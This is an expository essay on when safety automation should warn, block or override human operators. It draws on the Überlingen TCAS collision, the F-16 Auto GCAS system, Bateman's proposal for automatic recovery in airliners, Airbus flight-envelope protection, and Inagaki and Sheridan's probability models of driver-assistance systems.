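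The Tupolev's crew was obeying an order, so a general habit of obedience would not have saved them. The crew needed to know which order took priority, and their manuals were little help. One passage presented controllers' instructions and visual lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision. A table listed the response to "Climb, climb" under recommendations, while another page prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. The pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised with it in a simulator. The BFU considered the instructor's decision understandable from his point of view.

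The 757 crew did everything right, but if they had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. Obeying a coordinated order is safe only if the other crew doesn't do the opposite of its own order, and neither crew can check that in time. A common rule is therefore much more valuable than good judgement in one cockpit.

### How the rule changed

ICAO's 1997 training objectives already gave pilots the right advice, which was to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, but they were an attachment to a letter. The main operating procedures described TCAS only as "assisting" pilots. In August 2002 ICAO urged governments to correct their own documents and those of their airlines. In October the German investigators asked ICAO to make obeying TCAS compulsory. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that member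 states widely supported the change. New operating procedures followed in 2003, along with a requirement that every airline's operations manual cover the subject.

| Text | Duty after a resolution advisory | Room for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| German aeronautical publication, 2000 | Should follow; never do the opposite | Pilot sees the traffic and decides that no change of path is necessary |
| FAA circular, 2001 | Should respond immediately | Danger to the flight, or definite sight of the traffic |
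| ICAO procedures before the change | Use the advisory as assistance | Captain's "best judgement and full authority" |
| ICAO procedures, 2003 | Must follow immediately, even against a controller; must not do the opposite | Danger to the aircraft; captain's authority clause remains |

The Tupolev had already begun to descend when the order to climb came, so its crew could have broken the duty simply by continuing. ICAO's 2003 text covered this case only in a note. In 2004 the BFU also recommended that the rule itself explicitly ban maintaining a vertical rate in the wrong direction, as well as starting one.

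### Whether the exceptions bring the judgement back

Read literally, ICAO's procedures return the decision to the pilot. ICAO kept a clause stating that nothing in the procedures prevents captains from exercising their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict, and the 2003 version added the words "or avert a potential collision". The German bureau had criticised the earlier clause for granting a freedom incompatible with the design of TCAS. It accepted the principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but thought that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

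The exceptions differ in how much judgement they require. The visual exception to a terrain warning requires very little. It is available only by day in clear air, and a crew knows before any warning whether it is flying in those conditions. Even then, it must be immediately obvious from what the pilot sees that there is no danger. If the pilot has to work out whether the exception applies, it doesn't, and the pilot must climb.

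The exception "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane" is much more open to interpretation. A stall warning clearly meets it, but the 747 captain at Yaizu also thought he was choosing the safer path. A pilot with the same belief today could cite the safety exception to justify not climbing, and the authority clause to justify descending. Both are better read as covering dangers that TCAS cannot detect, such as an aircraft's inability to climb, and not a pilot's doubts about where the traffic is going. ICAO's text does not make this distinction, so pilots have to be taught it in training.

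The duty to obey needs exceptions. If an alert calls for a climb that would stall the aircraft, a rule without exceptions would oblige the crew to stall it. Supporters of operator authority are right that somebody must be able to recognise such cases. Unlike hard protection, a duty to obey leaves the pilot physically able to refuse, but the pilot must justify refusing.

A written duty also does not guarantee that crews will obey. The airline in the Pensacola crash already required immediate action. In 2010 a Polish Air Force crew continued its descent into fog at Smolensk, Russia, after a "Pull up" warning, and flew into the ground. Obeying has to become a habit, and habits depend on experience with the equipment. In 1981 the NTSB thought it reasonable to require immediate obedience partly because it believed design improvements had "virtually eliminated nuisance warnings". If crews had received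 an unwanted warning on every tenth approach, they would have had good reason to keep checking warnings before obeying them.

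## The case for letting the machine act

Requiring pilots to obey warnings does not help a pilot who has blacked out, and it did not save the crew at Smolensk, who kept descending after the "Pull up" warning. Some engineers conclude that the automated system should fly the recovery itself.

A machine can have the authority to act when the operator has not, as when a fighter's computer pulls the aircraft out of a dive, or to block what the operator is doing, as hard protection does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of system as filters between the operator and the controls. The filter almost always passes the pilot's command to the aircraft unchanged. When danger is close, it replaces the command, regardless of the pilot's reason for giving it. A system that takes over substitutes a prepared recovery manoeuvre, while a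 system that blocks usually substitutes the nearest command that is still safe.

### Six warning systems and an unchanged accident rate

Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, a fighter that often dives steeply at ground targets. Amy Burns, who managed collision-avoidance research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems before Auto GCAS without any change in the accident rate per flight hour. Warnings could not help pilots who were unconscious or unable to recover the aircraft. Other pilots ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early.

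The warnings may have helped even though the rate did not change, since the flying may have become more dangerous over the same years. But airliners had far fewer such crashes after GPWS arrived. The difference makes sense because an airliner has two pilots and hardly ever turns hard enough for either to lose consciousness. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a fighter pilot who loses consciousness under high g stays unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover.

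Waiting for a pilot to respond to an alert often takes too long. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor did not know whether the student or the computer had recovered the aircraft until he watched the cockpit recording.

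The system could have entered service much earlier. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, reports that it worked by the early 1990s but that the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of crashes involving disoriented pilots. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, reviewed that analysis and found that nobody had compared the number of crashes with the hours flown. After adding the flying hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots had reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or had been incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

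### How Auto GCAS chooses its moment

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, the computer works out the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points. It also keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. Let h(t) be the aircraft's predicted height above that profile, including a safety buffer, t seconds into the recovery. The pilot keeps control as long as

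min h(t) > 0 for all t ≥ 0

and the recovery starts when the minimum reaches zero. The calculation therefore tests whether the aircraft can still escape. EGPWS looks mainly at where the aircraft is heading, which would make it a constant nuisance to a pilot who dives at the ground on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference between being unharmed and being safe with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop.

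A fixed minimum altitude would be simpler, but the height an aircraft needs varies too much. Suppose it flies at a steady speed v in a dive of angle γ and pulls out at a constant load factor n, the number of g the pilot feels. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, the height lost is

Δh = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

At 450 knots and five g, an aircraft loses about 600 feet pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 2,100 feet pulling out of a 60-degree dive, not counting the altitude lost while rolling level. Doubling the speed quadruples both figures. If the system always took over at an altitude high enough for the steep dive, it would interrupt a lot of safe flying in the shallow one.

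The designers also had to decide how late an automatic recovery should start. They measured this as time available, which is the time left until a recovery would only just scrape the ground. This is shorter than the time until impact because the recovery itself takes several seconds. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up hard when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers settled on 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time available should not interrupt anyone who is flying deliberately.

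Burns's team set Auto GCAS to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available, which leaves a margin of roughly 160 to 530 feet in the 60-degree dive above. That time is too short for a pilot to start the recovery unaided, but long enough for a computer.

This partly answers Billings's objection that no monitor can distinguish a deliberate decision to do nothing from a failure to act. Auto GCAS doesn't need to make that distinction because it acts only when almost no pilot would choose to do nothing, provided that the map and the aircraft's position are correct. A warning has to come earlier to give the pilot time to react. An automatic recovery can therefore interrupt pilots less often, although each interruption is more forceful.

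Just before the system acts, arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display converge and an audible warning sounds. The system then rolls the aircraft to wings level, pulls five g and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. A conscious pilot can pull harder. The first pilot the system saved, late in 2014, had been diving steeply to fire at a ground target. He added his own pull, reached seven g and recovered at 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone.

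Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one escape manoeuvre. The designers chose this over having the computer calculate the best escape for each situation because engineers can check a fixed manoeuvre thoroughly in advance. Pilots also trusted it more readily because it matched what they had learned to do themselves.

### Why preventing collisions ranks third

The designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it put the system's main purpose last.

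"Do no harm" means that the recovery must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand, and that the pilot must be able to interrupt it. Auto GCAS does not act if a supporting system fails, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete the recovery.

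The "do not interfere" requirement means that pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without triggering the system, and that it must not act during landings. The pilot can turn it off or choose between two levels of protection. The normal setting has safety buffers that suit most flying. The minimum setting shrinks them for very low flight, so it provides less protection.

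The ranking leaves pilots unprotected if they fly into the ground during a landing or after a navigation failure. The designers accepted this because an unwanted recovery would do harm beyond the interruption itself. In a psychological study of the system's development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

AFRL's final test programme, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, no failures in 1,670 independent trials gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about one in 560 under similar conditions. But the testers deliberately triggered those recoveries, so the results are little evidence of how often the system would act unnecessarily on ordinary flights.

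The terrain map also contains no aircraft, so a sudden pull-up can put a fighter in the path of another one. About 24% of F-16 losses are mid-air collisions. AFRL therefore developed a companion system that links aircraft by radio and chooses among nine manoeuvres, including one that briefly locks the pilot's controls to hold the aircraft on its path. Researchers successfully flew a system combining air and ground collision avoidance in 2017. Several years later, AFRL reported that the system still could not enter service because no suitable data link was available for operational use.

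### The pilots saved so far

Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with AFRL and NASA, and its web page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli business gave the same figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. The total has risen slowly since July 2020, when AFRL counted 11 pilots and ten aircraft. In 2022 the Air Force also counted three F-22s saved. The F-22 uses the same recovery manoeuvre but triggers it at a preset altitude instead of scanning a map.

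Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. That judgement is nearly certain for the unconscious student. It is less certain for pilots who were awake, although the system activates so late that a pilot who has not yet pulled up has very little time left to do it. A count of unwanted recoveries would make the record easier to assess. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, and an AFRL specialist has said that it "essentially solved" the problem on the later F-16s.

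The US Navy and Marine Corps relied on warnings for longer. The terrain warning system in their F/A-18s gave the pilot escape instructions but did not take control. The services still lost several of the older Hornets between 2010 and 2016, and a newer EA-18G hit terrain near Mount Rainier in October 2024, killing both people on board, as Aviation Week reported. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy told Congress that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the previous two decades.

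Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, describes the automatic version for the older Hornets, which was due to reach squadrons in 2026. If the pilot does not respond to the warnings, the system levels the wings and pulls up, but it can't add thrust because those aircraft have manual throttles. Test crews spent 16 of their 64 flights looking for false warnings and unnecessary recoveries over desert and mountains, and found only minor anomalies in the whole campaign. The commander of one test squadron said that "extreme diligence is required" for any system that takes control away from a pilot. According to Aviation Week, the newer Super Hornets and Growlers are next.

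### Bateman's proposal for airliners

Don Bateman, the engineer behind GPWS, wanted something similar for airliners. He said aircraft should "refuse to be destroyed". He presented the idea as a personal view at a safety conference in Seoul in October 2007, and AeroSafety World (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reported it in detail. Bateman had seen recordings in which neither pilot acted for as long as 30 seconds after a warning.

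His system would act only if the crew responded to a terrain warning wrongly, too late or not at all. After the "Pull up" warning, it would wait at least six to nine seconds, then fly the escape maneuver with only seconds left before impact. The crew would not notice it in ordinary flight. Pilots would feel feedback through the controls and train with the system, so that an activation would not surprise them.

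Honeywell tried a prototype automatic recovery system on a modified Airbus A319 near Monterey, California. On three flights, the test pilot flew towards a mountain with instructions not to react to the alerts. Bateman said the pilot was reluctant to ignore "Pull up" at first, but the automatic recovery worked. His team also simulated three accidents on a computer to see whether the system would have saved the aircraft.

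| Accident | What the crew did | The re-creation |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 freighter near Kuala Lumpur, 1989 | Still setting radios and running a late checklist when the warning began, about 18 seconds before impact; only the flight engineer realised something was wrong | Recovery with hardly any height lost |
| Airbus A320 at Bahrain, 2000 | The captain pushed the nose down at night after a flap-speed warning; about 11 seconds of "Pull up" brought no response | Waited six seconds after the warnings and recovered about four seconds from impact |
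| Airbus A320 at Sochi, 2006 | The disoriented captain pushed the nose down after a similar warning; the copilot moved his own sidestick but never took control | Waited about 18 seconds after "Sink rate" and recovered five seconds from impact |

In each case the warning was correct and came early enough, but nobody acted on it in time. The re-creations suggest that a system could wait several seconds for the crew and still save the aircraft. They don't show how often the system would act when it shouldn't, because Bateman chose flights that had ended in a crash.

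Bateman wanted fewer than one unwanted activation per million flights. He put EGPWS warnings at about 30 per million flights with the best software and satellite positioning of 2003. If all these warnings were unwanted, the automatic system would have to stay inactive after at least 29 of every 30. Delaying activation would achieve much of this, because most crews would have responded by then or flown clear. Delay would not help if the map put a mountain in the wrong place and the crew could see that the way was clear. He therefore also required the system to be immune to sensor faults, which is difficult now that interference with satellite signals is common.

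At first the crew would have a switch to disable the system. Bateman expected some pilots to distrust the system as long as the switch existed, "and rightly so". He wanted to remove the switch after millions of flights without trouble. That number is about right statistically, because three million flights with no unwanted activations would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below one per million. The world's airlines make three million flights in about a month.

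When pilots asked Bateman whether he was taking control away from them, he said no, they could fly however they wanted, but "just don't do something stupid". This is fair to a crew that has failed to notice a mountain, but less fair to one that has identified a false warning in clear daylight and carried on, as the rules allow. Without the switch, that crew would get a pull-up it didn't need and had no way to refuse in advance. Bateman's view depends on such cases being rare enough to do less harm than the crashes the switch would allow.

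### What civil aircraft do already

Airline pilots still fly the terrain escape themselves, but some airliners can fly a collision-avoidance manoeuvre automatically. Airbus (2023) traces the idea to the Überlingen collision, after which the company connected TCAS to the autopilot.

According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic advisory arms the function. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot targets a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS marks as safe. Once the two aircraft are clear of each other, the autopilot returns the aircraft towards its original altitude at 1,000 feet per minute. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand at any point. If they are already flying by hand, they get steering guidance on their displays instead.

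Airbus examined more than 130,000 flights by its A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. Pilots evidently accept a machine that performs a manoeuvre they are already required to perform. The function should most help crews who mean to comply but react slowly, pull too hard or fall short of the required rate of climb or descent. It would not stop a crew from disconnecting the autopilot to follow a controller, as the Tupolev's pilots effectively chose to do at Überlingen. In early 2022, it was active on only slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft. Many of the others already had the necessary equipment, and their airlines only needed to activate the function.

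*VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study from SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, simulated automatic responses to TCAS advisories on every type of airliner that carries the system. The simulation combined models of aircraft encounters, pilot responses and altimeter errors. Automatic responses significantly improved safety if they began within four seconds of the advisory. This held whether half or all of the aircraft had the function, and whether crews let it respond every time or only as often as pilots respond by hand.

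The researchers also tested issuing the first advisory three seconds later and having the autopilot respond after two seconds, instead of the five that TCAS allows a pilot. This disrupted air traffic control less and produced advisories that pilots would find more acceptable. As with Auto GCAS, a faster response lets the system wait longer before it interrupts anyone. Another Airbus function can avoid the interruption altogether. When a traffic advisory sounds as an aircraft is about to level off, the function slows the climb or descent so that TCAS does not treat a normal levelling-off as a collision course.

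Some smaller aircraft can land themselves in an emergency. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for the single-engine Piper M600, takes over if a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport by distance, weather and runway length, transmits spoken messages to controllers, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who has recovered can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

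In December 2025 the system landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The aircraft's operator said that the system engaged automatically and that the two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it on. They had many minutes to change their minds, whereas an F-16 pilot has a second or two. Emergency landing is probably the easiest form of machine authority to defend, because a passenger with an unconscious pilot has no better option and a conscious pilot has plenty of time to override the system.

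### Limits that the pilot cannot push through

Blocking a pilot who is awake and giving commands is harder to justify than acting for one who isn't. The best argument for blocking comes from the terrain escape, in which a pilot climbs as steeply as possible to avoid hitting the ground. The pilot must raise the nose until the wing is close to its maximum lift, but if the angle between the wing and the oncoming air becomes too large, the wing stalls and the aircraft drops. In an aircraft without hard limits, the pilot has to pull up to the edge of the stall warning and hold the aircraft there as the speed changes, and an error can give up needed height or cause a crash.

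On an Airbus with hard protection, the pilot pulls the sidestick fully back and holds it there. In the normal control mode, the pilot can pull as hard and as quickly as possible without risking a stall, because the computers hold the wing just short of that point. They also keep the aircraft within its structural load limit, which is 2.5 g with the flaps up. If the aircraft gets too slow, the engines go to full thrust automatically. On the A320, selecting full thrust also retracts the speed brakes, which the crew at Cali had forgotten to retract.

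Pilots don't usually pull hard in an escape manoeuvre. Bateman's recordings showed that a quarter of a g was routine close to an airport. Because lift grows with the square of speed, an aircraft at 1.3 times its stalling speed can produce lift equal to almost 1.7 times its weight, which leaves nearly 0.7 g to spare. Over three seconds, an extra quarter of a g lifts the aircraft about 36 feet above the path it would otherwise have followed, while 0.7 g lifts it about 100 feet. Some of those gentle pulls may have been enough for a mild alert, but fear of stalling also gives pilots a reason to hold back, which hard protection removes.

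The protection also helped in an emergency unrelated to terrain. In 2009 an A320 lost power in both engines over New York and came down in the Hudson River, flying very slowly at the end. The NTSB found that the protection had allowed the captain to pull the sidestick fully back without risking a stall, but that the same software had weakened his nose-up commands just before the aircraft hit the water.

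Defenders of soft limits, such as Boeing's, can reply that a skilled pilot could get the same climb by holding the aircraft at the edge of the stall warning, and could exceed a limit if that were the only way to survive. The comparison therefore depends on how often frightened pilots fly that accurately and how often exceeding the limit would save them. A stalled wing produces less lift, so exceeding the stall limit would almost never help a crew clear a mountain. The case for soft limits is stronger for bank angle and structural load, where briefly exceeding the limit may only damage the aircraft.

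Hard protection depends on good data. If the speed sensors fail, an Airbus can revert to a mode in which the pilot can stall it by continuing to pull back, as happened on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. A pilot who has learned that pulling fully back is always safe may then be in more danger than one who never had the protection.

The limits also do not account for the ground. The aircraft at Bahrain and Sochi were both A320s with hard protection, and both captains flew them into the sea by pushing the nose down, which the limits allowed. Bateman credited flight-envelope protection with reducing loss-of-control accidents, but these captains needed a computer that would pull up rather than one that would prevent a stall.

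## When removing the operator's choice makes a system safer: a probability model

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) compare these two kinds of intervention, acting for the operator and blocking the operator, with a plain warning. They ask whether the machine may ever start a trading of authority, in which control passes between human and machine.

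Both of their cases come from driving. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. In the other, the driver begins to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. Aviation has equivalents. A crew that does not respond to "Pull up" has missed an action, while the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen took a wrong one by descending against an order to climb.

### True states and judged states

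The model distinguishes the actual situation from the computer's judgement of it. The road is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either acting (A) or not (NA). Quotation marks indicate the computer's judgement, so P("U"|S) is the probability that the computer judges a safe road to be unsafe.

In the braking case, the computer judges the road first. If it finds the road unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it intervenes if it concludes that the driver is not. Suppose the road really is unsafe and the driver really is doing nothing. The computer prevents the accident only if it gets both judgements right. A warning also needs the driver to respond, so the chances of preventing the accident are:

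Warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(responds)

Automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the computer recognises 98% of unsafe roads and 99% of inactive drivers, and that 70% of drivers respond properly to the warning. The warning then prevents about 68% of the accidents, and automatic braking prevents about 97%.

In the lane-change case, the computer starts with the driver. It infers the intention to change lanes, for example from frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the next lane is clear. It can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel (soft protection) or disregard the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). If the lane is not clear, the chances of preventing a collision are:

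Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(gives up after the warning)

Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(gives up on feeling the resistance)

Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Automatic braking and hard protection therefore prevent more accidents than a warning whenever some drivers ignore warnings. The assumptions nearly guarantee this result. A warning's chance of success is multiplied by the probability that the driver heeds it, which cannot exceed one, and the model assumes that an automatic action always works once it begins. Real automatic actions can start too late or be too weak. The model is more informative about the computer's mistakes.

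### Why equally frequent mistakes differ in cost

In this model, a warning and an automatic action have the same trigger, and the driver's response matters only after it. They therefore produce wrong interventions equally often, although the consequences are quite different. On a safe road with a driver who is not braking, the probability of a wrong intervention is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), whether the computer sounds a buzzer or applies the brakes. For a driver making a safe lane change, it is P("A"|A) × P("U"|S) in all three designs.

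| Mistake | If the computer warns | If the computer acts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe road, driver rightly not braking | Driver may come to distrust the system | Sudden braking; a car behind may hit this one |
| Unsafe road, driver already braking | Confusion or annoyance | Braking slightly harder than the driver expected |
| Clear lane, driver changing lanes | Annoyance | Soft: driver must push harder. Hard: driver loses the chance to change lanes |
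| Driver not changing lanes at all | Annoyance | Usually nothing that the driver can feel |

In the last row, the warning is the more troublesome design, because a driver who isn't turning the wheel won't notice that it has become stiffer unless the computer also sounds an alert.

The error rates are equal only if both designs decide at the same moment. An automatic system can wait longer, as Auto GCAS does, and Inagaki and Sheridan note that the extra time to gather information could reduce the computer's mistakes. They are less hopeful about reducing false alarms in the lane-change case, because engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers and no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and in their sense of risk.

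### Putting a price on the operator's choice

Inagaki and Sheridan describe these drawbacks in words but do not calculate their combined effect. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) had already provided a way to do so in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. They compare a human with a machine by expected value, using how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and the value of right and wrong decisions. The condition below applies similar reasoning to an operator who can refuse an alert. It appears in neither paper, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

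Let O be the odds that an alert is true, L the loss from an accident that nobody prevents, and c the cost of a needless response. Operators who are free to choose ignore a share m of true alerts and a share n of false ones. Each true alert comes with 1/O false alerts on average. Forcing a response to all of them saves m × L, because it prevents the accidents that operators would have let happen. It also adds n/O needless responses, at a cost of n × c/O. Forcing the response is therefore better when

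O × L/c > n/m

Suppose there are 20 false alerts for every true one, and operators ignore 30% of the true alerts and 90% of the false ones. Then O is 1/20 and n/m is 3. If an accident costs 1,000 times as much as a needless response, the left side is 50, which is greater than 3, so the designer should force the response. Over 21 alerts, operators who are free to choose make an average of two needless responses and have an average of 0.3 accidents, for a total cost of 302c. Operators who must respond make 20 needless responses and have no accidents, for a total cost of 20c.

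If a wrong intervention is as deadly as the accident, L/c is 1 and the left side falls to 0.05. Forcing the response would then cause 18 extra disasters for every 0.3 it prevented. It breaks even when L/c is 60. Since c is an average, it can include a small chance of catastrophe. Even if needless responses were otherwise harmless, forcing the response would do more harm than good once more than one in 60 of them ended in an accident as bad as the one the alert was meant to prevent.

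Even an accurate computer can give 20 false alerts for every true one. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the computer recognises 99% of dangerous situations and misjudges one safe situation in 500. In 10,000 situations, it will give about one true alert and 20 false ones. The rarer the danger, the less likely any alert is to be true, so a low error rate per situation is a poor guide to how far to trust the next alert.

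The ratio n/m measures how well operators tell false alerts from true ones. If they can't tell at all, they ignore the same share of each and the ratio is 1, whether they ignore few alerts or many. A pilot in cloud at night may be close to this. In clear daylight, the same pilot might ignore 90% of false terrain warnings and only 1% of true ones, so n/m would be 90. With O at 1/20 and L/c at 1,000, forcing the response would be right at night but wrong in clear daylight, much as ICAO's exception for daylight and clear conditions implies. If L/c were 10,000, forcing would be right in clear daylight too, so the case for the exception depends on how much harm a needless climb does.

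A rule rarely produces complete obedience. If it reduces the ignored shares from m and n to m′ and n′, the threshold on the right side of the condition becomes (n − n′)/(m − m′). A rule that halves both shares leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold rises if the rule mostly affects alert crews who had correctly recognised false warnings, while confused crews go on ignoring true ones. If n fell from 0.9 to 0.2 but m only from 0.3 to 0.2, the threshold would rise from 3 to 7. An automatic pull-up avoids this problem because it acts even when the crew would have ignored the rule.

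### The same alert at different speeds

Whether the pilot or the automation should decide can change within seconds. When an airliner loses an engine during the take-off roll, the crew should stop if the aircraft is below its decision speed, V1, and otherwise continue. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a mathematical analysis of who should decide when a sensor reports an engine failure. The report may be false, and the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate. The losses come from stopping needlessly, taking off when the crew should have stopped, and running off the end of the runway after trying to stop too late.

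If the alert comes far below V1, expected loss is lower when the pilot decides, even allowing for the pilot's delays and mistakes. This is probably because the pilot still has time to recognise a false alert. If the alert comes so close to V1 that neither pilot nor computer could start braking in time, the automation does better, because a pilot may still try to stop. Between these extremes, which does better depends on the particular probabilities and losses.

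Inagaki also found that displaying "Go" or "Abort" to the pilot, instead of only reporting an engine failure, could in theory make the expected losses under human and machine authority equal close to V1. In a flight simulator, the new display helped people decide correctly, but some still overran the runway when they had full authority. Nobody did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off. The analysis therefore supports operator authority early in the take-off roll and machine authority at the end, even for the same alert and pilot.

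### What drivers accepted in the simulator

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings with automatic action in a moving driving simulator. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives crash counts for what appears to be the same experiment. Ten students drove along a simulated expressway at about 80 kilometres per hour while answering a spoken sum every three seconds, a task meant to make them less aware of the traffic. Lane closures forced either them or other drivers to change lanes. Each figure below is the number of collisions in 20 encounters.

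| Situation | No support | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student changes lanes with a faster car in the blind spot | 13 | 1 | 3 (steering blocked) |
| Another car cuts in and brakes sharply | 7 | 2 | 0 (automatic braking) |

According to the model, blocking the steering should prevent at least as many collisions as a warning. It prevented slightly fewer here, but a difference of two collisions among ten drivers is too small to tell us much. Every student drove without support first, so practice may explain some of the improvement in both supported conditions.

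The students rated the warning and the automatic action as equally effective in both situations. They accepted automatic braking as readily as a braking warning, but found blocked steering significantly less acceptable than a lane-change warning, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake.

Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them doing what they want. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, distinguishes the same two kinds of authority and sees no serious concerns about the first. Surprise may also explain the resistance. A driver can see the car that makes automatic braking necessary, but not a car in the blind spot, so blocked steering may seem to have no cause. Inagaki and colleagues found that drivers accepted the system taking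 control as long as it could not surprise them. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, also report that people did not always appreciate a safety intervention whose purpose they did not understand.

A later study suggests that the dislike of blocking may not be fixed. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared all three designs in a simulator. Drivers found hard protection as acceptable as soft protection or a warning, and hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection.

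Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) tested soft protection, a seemingly natural compromise, in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*. They found it effective, but drivers who reasoned wrongly about an uncertain situation could undo some of the benefit. For instance, a driver who has just watched a fast car go by might think the stiff wheel is a late reaction to that car, push through the resistance and hit the next one. This reasoning seems sensible to the driver, but in the model it lowers the probability that the driver gives up the manoeuvre after feeling the resistance.

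### What the model leaves out

The break-even condition treats m as a constant, but operators who have heard many false alerts may start to ignore true ones. This would raise m and strengthen the case for forcing the response, but the false alerts also lower O, which weakens the case. The condition also leaves out accidents that happen because annoyed operators have switched the system off.

Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently. If it wrongly detects a lane change 5% of the time and misjudges a clear lane 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, it makes both mistakes together once in 400 cases. They treat this combination as negligible. If one fault, such as a bad sensor, caused both errors, the rate could be as high as one in 20. The operator's errors can also coincide with the machine's. Fog can hide an obstacle from both the camera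 and the driver, and a wrong position can cause errors in both a terrain warning and the pilot's map.

People also behave differently once they have the system. In an experiment described by Inagaki (2005), 20 students used a cruise control that could brake only gently and alerted them when they had to brake harder themselves. After seven trials with correct alerts, the system failed to give one, and the students reacted significantly later than before. They had begun to judge the need for braking by the alert instead of the traffic. In computer simulations of drivers who had come to rely on cruise control, alerts alone led to significantly more accidents than alerts backed by automatic braking. Automation can therefore cause some of the inattention that is then a reason to automate more.

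Japanese regulators worried about this effect, and by 2011 carmakers had limited automatic emergency braking to reducing the damage from a collision instead of avoiding it. Inagaki thought the worry deserved closer study. He argued that drivers would not stake their lives on an emergency system, because it works for only a few seconds, which is too short for them to use their freed attention or to step in if the system fails. This argument seems to overlook that a driver who trusts the brakes can benefit by paying less attention for the whole journey.

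Adaptation can also improve safety. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, had 42 drivers face four lane-change hazards in a simulator once a week for four weeks. The drivers had no help in the first week. After that, the system stiffened the wheel for three of the hazards and took over the steering when the other car was in the blind spot. Crashes, which included passes less than a second from collision, fell from 77 in 168 encounters to 26 when the system was introduced, then to eight and finally to none as the drivers received more training.

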